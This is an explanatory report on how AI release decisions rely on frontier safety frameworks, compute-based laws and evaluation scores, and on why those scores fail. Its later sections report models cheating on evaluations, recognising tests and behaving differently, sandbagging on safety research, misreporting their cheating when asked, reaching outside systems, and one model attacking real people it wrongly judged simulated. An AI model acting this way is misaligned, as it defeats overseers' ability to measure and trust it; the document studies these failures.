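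On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model can reach this level by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, and writing working attacks on them, without human help. OpenAI based its conclusion on test results from the previous few days and on expert judgment. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, began monitoring the model's reasoning during training and testing, and arranged for government agencies to test the model.

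OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first Critical model. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but give only a small group of testers access to its full cybersecurity abilities. The gate therefore delayed some work and restricted access to those abilities, but it did not stop the release. OpenAI reported a result that was against its commercial interest, which suggests that developers don't always act on the incentive to find low scores. But a company that sells security tools may also benefit from a reputation for having the strongest model, so the incentive is weaker here than it would be for biological weapons.

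OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by mid-August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, which is one reason a developer might prefer to stay below a threshold.

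Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could become dangerous, for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people and automated AI research. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each level to give itself time to prepare. Once a model reaches a level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a governance body within the company must accept the case before general release.

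The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks both begin with a maximum-score gate, require safeguards when a system scores high, and leave the final decision to the company. Both also make some allowance for competitors. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI makes the change publicly and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind argues that its measures will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic made the same argument when it dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their allowances within a system of thresholds.

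### Laws based on computing power and revenue

Governments have mostly used a developer's revenue or the computing power used to train its models, rather than test scores, to decide which developers to regulate. They measure computing power as the number of arithmetic operations performed in training.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | August 2025 |
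| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue is above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

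The numbers in the second column determine only who is covered. A developer that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations takes on more duties but has not failed a test. Under the EU law, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

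In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for thresholds based on training compute, on the grounds that computing power is related to a model's abilities, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. A developer usually knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. Hiding that use would require hiding thousands of chips and a very large bill. A test score comes later, and it depends on who wrote the test and how much effort they put into it.

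Heim and Koessler also accept that computing power is an imperfect guide to risk, and recommend it only as a first filter. One reason is that training methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year, as in Anthropic's example. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today is above the EU's line. Two years later, a developer could train a model just as capable and dangerous with about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the line.

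Revenue is an even weaker guide to a model's capability. A legislature can use it to spare small companies from paperwork, but a start-up with no sales could train a very capable model and avoid California's heavier duties. Anthropic's old policy made more limited use of inputs. A fourfold increase in effective compute triggered tests, and the results determined which safeguards the model needed. Similarly, the EU law requires developers to evaluate models above its compute threshold.

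Of the laws in the table, only the EU's gives a regulator a clear way to stop a release. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The duties listed for the three states do not include getting approval before release. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers, a trade publication. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's audits as the first any state has required of these developers. An annual audit can reveal that a company ignored its own procedures, but it may come months after the release.

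California's law gives companies' promises some legal force, because large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. If a framework commits a company to hold back a model in certain circumstances, releasing it in those circumstances could break the law. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework, so a regulator would not necessarily enforce its Responsible Scaling Policy.

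### Government access before release

No US federal law requires developers to pass a test before they release a model. In June 2026, the president issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create any licensing requirement.

The government used stronger powers the same month. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the result was a licensing system in practice.

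Supporters of government testing can point out that officials have no sales to lose from a bad result and may know about threats that companies don't. But companies publish their thresholds, while in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information, a technology news site. The public therefore can't tell which test results, if any, would lead the government to hold a model back.

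## How AI evaluation scores go wrong

A company or government that bases release decisions on test results needs those results to be accurate. In 2026, developers and outside testers found serious problems in several widely used evaluations. Some questions were faulty, and some models had seen the answers in training. Newer models also break test rules and often recognise when they are being tested, so even well-written questions can produce a misleading score.

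### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of how well AI models can program. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems used to compare models. Each problem is based on a bug that was reported and fixed in a public software project. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix. It changes the code, and automatic tests that it can't see then check whether the bug is gone and the rest of the software still works.

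The first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair problems. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers judging each, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that passed. Scores on these problems rose quickly at first, but then the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company tried to find out whether the models or the remaining problems caused the slowdown.

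OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the 138, was a check so narrow that it rejected working fixes. One check required a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the checks covered work that the model had no reason to do. For example, one problem described only one of three bugs that a programmer had fixed at once, but the checks covered all three.

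These flaws lower scores because a model can write a good fix and still fail. If nobody could solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84% on the benchmark (418 out of 500). The best models already scored 81%, so their scores had little room to rise. The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably much lower.

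Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises scores. The bug reports and the human fixes are public, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of these problems, the checks required a setting that the bug report did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the setting's name and the later software version that introduced it. If the model solved all 31 problems from memory, contamination added about 6 percentage points to its score, but some of the solutions may have been good guesses.

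OpenAI then used its GPT-5 model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model reproduced the human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its reference number. Each model had therefore seen at least some of the answers, but OpenAI did not report how many, so we can't correct the scores.

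The two errors work in opposite directions, but they don't simply cancel out. A model that remembers the human fix has its biggest advantage on the faulty problems, because it has no other way to get the right function name. Once models have solved most of the fair problems, a higher score may mainly reflect how much of the benchmark they saw in training. OpenAI reached this conclusion and stopped reporting the scores.

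The problem affects safety decisions as well as advertising, because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering as part of its Preparedness Framework. Faulty evaluation tasks could hide growth in this ability, and contamination could show growth where there was little.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's probes had found less contamination there, and no model could recite a complete fix. Less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after finding that roughly 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). In its account of the audit, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

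### Unclear definitions and missing statistics

A more basic weakness of many benchmarks is that nobody has settled what they measure. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Roughly half tested something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition. Suppose a benchmark defines harmlessness as refusing dangerous requests. A model that refuses every request, including a question about how to store bleach safely, would get the same perfect score as a model that refuses only dangerous ones.

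A test can also measure a second skill by accident. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article by Bean, Hafner and colleagues about the review, gives the example of benchmarks that require answers in a particular data format. A model that knows the answers but gets the format wrong will appear to lack the knowledge. The article suggests testing models separately on the formatting alone, so that researchers can tell the two failures apart.

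Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, readers can't tell whether a small lead is luck. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, scores rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. If we treat the 500 problems as a random sample and the two results as independent, the typical error in that difference is about 2.6 percentage points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise. With 100 problems, the typical error would be about 5.9 points, and a model could easily gain 6 points by chance.

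However, a statistical test would not have revealed the contamination, because a model that has memorised some of the answers will beat an equally skilled model that hasn't, no matter how many times researchers repeat the comparison. The review found that 38% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or exams, which increases the risk of contamination.

The review covered benchmarks published at academic conferences. Developers write many of their own tests for dangerous capabilities, so its percentages may not apply to those tests. But outsiders would find it harder to check those tests for the same faults, because developers often keep the questions private.

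### Breaking the rules of a test

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report, had a different kind of trouble when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR usually summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives the model more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks has a time horizon of eight hours. The hours are how long a person would take, and the model may finish much sooner.

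GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids, such as accessing hidden information about the answer. The model's result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
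|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs with cheating left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

A made-up example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose METR gives a model ten of its longest tasks, and the model solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if METR drops the five runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is shorter than these tasks in the first case and longer in the other two, where METR has few tasks, if any, of greater length to estimate it from. Dropping the runs also removes half of the most useful data, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

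None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with programming it never did. Cheating also depends partly on how the instructions are worded, so the same model might have cheated less with a different prompt.

METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. They may well be right, but they came mostly from evidence other than the test METR had designed for the purpose.

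The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has found that cheating is common among models from different developers. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model has to find text hidden in a simulated computer system. The model may hack the system, but only within stated limits. AISI used another AI model to read the full record of each attempt and flag any action outside those limits. Every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to. The true rates are probably higher than the measured ones because the AI reader misses some cases.

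More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI infers that the details of a model's training strongly affect how much it cheats, which suggests that developers could reduce cheating. But developers have known about the cheating for more than a year and have not eliminated it. One test had no honest solution because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model kept trying, to the point of attempting to reach AISI's own testing systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

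METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed and reported much of the misconduct itself, so METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR added that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside it.

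### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers have published several rates for models released in 2026, but they measured different things. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 mentioned that it recognized a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers who looked only for such remarks would have missed most of this awareness. The 80% would be easier to interpret alongside the false alarm rate, since a model that took every conversation for a test would correctly identify 100% of evaluations.

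Anthropic also looks for signs of awareness in a model's internal calculations. It found that in about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to an online summary also titled *Evaluation Awareness*. For later models, Anthropic has reported the share of transcripts in which such awareness was connected to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives this share as 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

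The highest rate comes from AISI's recent pre-release tests, which it described on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider the possibility and dismiss it, so this does not mean that Mythos 5.2 believed it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. We also can't subtract 43 from 96 to find how much awareness Anthropic missed, because the two organisations used different tests and counted different things.

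A model's awareness that it is being tested matters much less if it would have acted the same way anyway. A student who was never going to cheat doesn't distort an exam result by noticing a hidden camera. The post by cheema argues that Anthropic has measured this awareness carefully but offers little or no estimate of how much it changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

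*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that directly measured how models' behaviour changes when they are told that a task is part of a benchmark. The task tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, and in one of two conditions the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of AI behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without that sentence and 7% with it. The sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, for which the rates were 57% and 53%.

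If real users' requests were like the first condition and a developer's tests were like the second, the developer would measure about a fifth of the true rate of cheating. We don't know whether this happens in practice. The experiment took a couple of days, the sentence was an unusually blatant hint, and the result comes from one artificial task, chosen because earlier models had shown the clearest effect on it. The author calls the finding very tentative.

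Models can also behave worse when they think they are being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

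Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such conduct as important evidence, even though a developer might want to excuse it because the model thought no real people were involved. A model that can convince itself that a real person is simulated could behave the same way after release.

Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible. In another set of tests, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. Ivanov notes in an online forum post that Apollo Research,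 which tests models for deception, gave strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Opus 4.6.

Even a fall in how often a model mentions being tested can be ambiguous. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. As Transformer explains, the model may have been worse at spotting tests, or it may have spotted them without saying so. We can't tell which from its written remarks alone.

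CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reported that AISI had found models could sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when prompted, but had not yet seen them try it spontaneously. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) points to a later OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra sandbagged on safety research tasks.

### Reading the transcripts

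Testers can check a score by reading transcripts, the records of what a model did and the reasoning it wrote down. AISI does this by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and it knows of no case in which successful cheating inflated a published result. However, this check can only catch cheating that its staff are able to recognise. It also delays results, which is a serious drawback when developers release new models every few months.

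Asking the model is quicker but unreliable. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. In other cases, a model questioned in writing whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

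Even a large review of AI test transcripts can miss incidents. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems after a faulty setup connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first identified three such incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan had left out a group of transcripts from runs with internet access, in which Anthropic later found a fourth.

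Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Nobody could read that many transcripts, so a search on this scale has to rely on an AI model and will miss whatever that model overlooks. Here the reviewer came from the same family as the models under investigation.

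### Private and realistic tasks

Private tasks are the most direct defence against contamination. For GDPval, OpenAI had experts in different occupations write new tasks, and trained reviewers judged each answer as a whole. A model can't remember an answer that nobody has published, and a human reviewer can accept a good solution that an automatic check would reject. OpenAI concedes that this takes a lot of resources. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking for faulty questions. Independent engineers could examine SWE-bench Pro only because many of its tasks were public.

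A private task can still look like a test to a model. To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI has taken samples of real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model respond in its place, a method it calls deployment simulation. Transformer reports that on programming tasks from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something in about one task in 400 that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. At that rate, someone who gives the model 20 tasks a day would see such a case about once every 20 working days.

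Testers can also examine and alter a model's internal calculations, for instance to weaken its recognition of a test and see whether its behaviour changes. Developers decide how much of this access to give outside testers. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need it, because models sometimes recognise a test without showing it in their written reasoning. Apollo expects that without it, governments and independent testers may soon struggle to verify claims about whether people can keep control of a model.

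### Stating how confident the testers are

When tests can't give a firm answer, evaluators can at least state how sure they are. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but it had too few hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Taking other evidence into account, it judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

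Three months later, METR relied even more on other evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with a staff member. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain but thought full automation of AI research unlikely. It also judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on one programming task and what Anthropic had told it.

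These statements are more informative than a bare score because readers can see what the conclusion depends on. They can still be wrong if the developer's information is incomplete, and the developer has some influence over the published text. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 before METR approved the final versions. OpenAI had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information. METR therefore advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

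## Which findings on exams carry over to AI release tests

A finding about exit exams applies to AI release tests only if its cause in schools is also present at AI companies. Many of the causes involve the adults who prepare students, mark papers and report results, and AI companies have staff who do similar jobs. Other findings depend on the test-taker being a person who needs a diploma.

### Findings that carry over

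Exam scores become inflated when teachers can predict which skills and question types will come up. AI developers can often predict this too, because many tests are public. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a check on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems of the same kind in 2024, and some models' accuracy was as much as 13% lower on them.

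In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a similar gap. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They kept the total amount of training fixed and raised the site's share of the training examples from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A class that spent most of its week on past papers would show the same pattern. Neither study examined a release test, but developers could prepare for one in the same way, so this finding carries over.

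New York teachers who marked their own school's Regents exams probably raised scores out of sympathy. An AI company is more likely to be motivated by sales, so the Regents case is only indirect evidence about developers. Pollution audits in Gujarat, India, are a better parallel, because industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had independent agencies repeat the measurements. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Auditors often charged less than the readings would have cost to take, so some probably never took them.

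A developer that tests its own model has at least as much control over the result as those plants had. Even if a computer program does the marking, the developer's staff decide how hard to test, which runs to count and how to treat unclear results. The finding of leniency therefore carries over, although its extent at AI companies is unknown.

Allowing retakes, for a total of five attempts, lets many students who are slightly below the cut pass, and a developer can get the same effect by testing several versions of a model and releasing whichever one passes. Suppose a model's safeguards must block at least 990 of 1,000 attacks, and each version's true block rate is only 98.5%. A single version has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests five versions, with fresh attacks each time, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%. With 27 versions, it is over 95%.

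Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let some developers withdraw scores they didn't like. To see how much luck affected scores, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, but the result of this experiment doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the rules.

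Repeated tests make false passes more likely only if the developer may discard its failures. If it has to count every result, repeated tests can instead reduce the role of luck. For example, if a developer ran 5,000 attacks on a version that blocks 98.5% of attacks on average, that version would have well under a 1% chance of scoring 99% or higher. A school can't examine a student 5,000 times, but a developer can often run that many attacks.

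The need for an audit test also carries over, and the fresh mathematics problems served as one. Keeping the stakes of an audit test low is harder for AI, because any published score can help sell a model, whereas schools have little reason to prepare for NAEP. Developers would soon prepare for the audit test as they do for the main one unless the testers kept its questions private.

### Findings that carry over only in part

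Elementary schools took time from history and science because the school week has a fixed number of hours. An AI developer can buy more computing power, so training for a test doesn't have to reduce other training. But training one behaviour can directly change another, as if extra algebra lessons made students worse at history.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations of about −0.7. The study compared finished models, so it can't show that training for the refusal tests caused the unnecessary refusals, though this is a natural explanation. If a release test measured only refusals, a developer could pass it by making the model less useful.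 A second test on harmless requests would expose this.

The findings on inflated scores carry over least well to release tests that a model passes by scoring low, such as tests of its ability to help make weapons. Leaked questions would tend to raise the score, making the model less likely to pass. A developer that expected particular tasks could train the model to fail at them while related dangerous skills survived, but running a weak test would usually be easier. The Gujarat plants are a closer parallel than any exam, because they also needed readings below a limit, and their auditors supplied them.

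Retakes also work differently when a lower score is safer. Suppose a model passes if it completes at most ten of 50 dangerous tasks, and it would average 12 over many runs. It has about a 32% chance of passing in one run. If the developer makes five independent runs and reports the lowest score, the chance of a false pass rises to about 85%. If the rule uses the highest score instead, the chance falls to about 0.3%. A regulator should therefore encourage repeated runs of such tests and count the highest score.

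### Harms to people and the cost of mistakes

The effects of exit exams on dropout, and any effects on incarceration and earnings, don't carry over because they happen to people who lose a diploma or expect to lose one. A model that fails a test doesn't leave school or look for a job, so the harm from not releasing it falls on other people.

A school that wrongly fails a student mostly harms that student. When it wrongly passes one, some of the harm may fall on employers and colleges, but the evidence from Texas and Florida suggests that barely earned diplomas made little difference to what employers paid. Wrongly passing an AI model can hurt people who never chose to use it. Wrongly failing one loses the developer sales and deprives customers of a useful product, which could matter a great deal if they needed it for medical research or for defending computer systems.

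The cutoff should depend on how harmful each mistake is. Suppose releasing a dangerous model does 99 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. Then a model is worth releasing only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 1%. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the limit would be 50%. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the 99-to-1 ratio is more realistic, and the developer should hold the model back when the evidence is unclear. For a model that is sometimes rude, the two mistakes may be about equally harmful.

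A wrong fail is also easier to correct than a wrong pass, because the developer can improve the model and test it again. After a wrong pass, the developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded. A developer that chooses its own passing score will tend to set it too low, because it receives the revenue from a release and bears only part of the harm. School districts in Costrell's model set low standards for a similar reason.

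### Differences from schools

To teach to an exam, teachers have to notice a pattern in past papers, plan lessons around it and persuade students to practise. AI developers can train a model directly on a test, or on thousands of imitations of it, and training will strengthen whatever behaviour earns a higher score, even if the developers don't understand how the test works.

It is also harder to check where an AI cut score should be. The Massachusetts researchers could compare about 24,000 students who scored close to the mathematics cut and follow them for years. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had only 192 models, in what they believe is the largest study of its kind. They split the models in half and used one half to find the 25 questions on a benchmark that best separated safer models from less safe ones. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent power to separate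 models on one benchmark and 38% on another. A statistical correction raised the figures to 68% and 76%, so a small sample can be used, but only with care.

Adding more models may help less than it seems. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few originals. Counting each one separately would be like treating a hundred students from the same class as a national sample.

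When a school wrongly passes a student, one person has an undeserved diploma, but every copy of an AI model shares its faults. If a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations would miss the problem about 90% of the time. Over 100 million conversations a day, that model would give dangerous advice 10,000 times a day. The small samples that are good enough for a classroom test can't rule out failures this rare.

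A pass can also go out of date when the developer updates the model. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports safety estimates for successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On a scale where higher means safer, the estimate rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 in November.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Students always know when they are taking an exam, but this does little to distort the results, because a student can't demonstrate algebra she hasn't learned. A safety test meant to measure how a model usually behaves is more like a driving test, because a driver who usually speeds can keep to the limit while the examiner is in the car.

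### Researchers disagree about the comparison

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that AI tests resemble school tests but that gaming is a worse problem for AI, because "nothing stands between evaluation and the model's adaptation to game it". It also draws a comparison with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. It adds that a model could learn to do this without anyone intending it.

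The claim about adaptation is overstated. A model's weights don't normally change while it takes a test, and people at the company choose what to train it on next. They can keep some questions out of training and check for leaks. But the article is right that training can exploit a weakness nobody noticed, so good intentions offer less protection at an AI company than at a school.

Other researchers think methods from student testing work well on AI. They mostly use item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, a test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and the chance rises with ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of an online textbook, reports that item response models fit AI benchmark data well. It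 says this is because the data have the same structure as exam results, with right and wrong answers to questions of varying difficulty. It doesn't claim that AI systems are like people.

The methods have found faults in AI tests. Truong and colleagues describe a check that flagged about 8.8% of GSM8K's problems as invalid. In one error, the marking accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". After the researchers removed the faulty problems, DeepSeek-R1 moved from ninth to second among 11 models. The methods can also make tests much shorter. On a safety benchmark with 4,985 questions, about 31 well-chosen ones gave a reliable estimate.

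Sühr and colleagues object that a score can lose its meaning when a machine takes the test. Someone who passes the bar exam has probably also learned not to invent court cases, because the people who pass have all had similar training. An AI system can pass and still invent them, and a US judge has sanctioned three lawyers who cited fake cases generated by AI. A test can be used to compare two groups only if members of each group with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting each score. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and researchers have to check for it before they use a human test on models.

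It may not hold between models either. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Raising a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points would add about 176 correct answers in law but about 30 in chemistry. A developer could therefore raise the overall score by training on law without making the model more generally capable.

Defenders of benchmarks reply that models often keep the same ranking when researchers rebuild a test with new questions. Sühr and colleagues accept this for models trained on the same data, but point out that the scores can change a lot. This matters for release decisions because whether a model meets a cut score depends on its score rather than its rank, and even the safest model on the market could be too dangerous to release.

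These positions are more compatible than they sound. A statistical model can describe a table of answers accurately even if we don't know what the answers measure, and Stanford AIMS Lab also calls validity "the hard part". Truong and colleagues explicitly leave safety evaluation out of their framework, because the right response to a safety question can depend on context and values. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied the methods to safety, a single overall measure explained only 47% of the differences between models and fitted the data badly. Three measures, covering strictness in refusing, truthfulness and harm that depends on context, explained 77%. So the tools transfer, but a single "safety score" like an exam mark doesn't seem justified.

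The objection from Sühr and colleagues doesn't affect the main findings on incentives either. People coach, mark leniently and report selectively when a score matters to them, and they can do so even when what is being tested has no human mind, as with the Gujarat factories.

### Hidden questions and limits on retesting

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence against preparation. Cruz and Aji propose an "LLM Olympiad" in which organisers keep even the types of task secret. Each developer commits to one version of its model before the event, and the organisers run every model in the same way. They publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed question file in advance and the questions themselves afterwards, to prove that they haven't changed them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes something closer to the SAT or a bar exam, with supervised testing and a fixed share of the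 questions replaced each round. Both are proposals, although some research competitions already release their test data only during the event.

The main drawbacks of a private test are the difficulty of writing good questions and the loss of outside scrutiny. Faults like those in SWE-bench can go unnoticed in a private test for a long time. Cruz and Aji would deal with this by publishing everything later, but the organisers would then need a new set of questions for each event. The question writers could not help develop the competing models, and many of the people best able to write the questions already work for developers.

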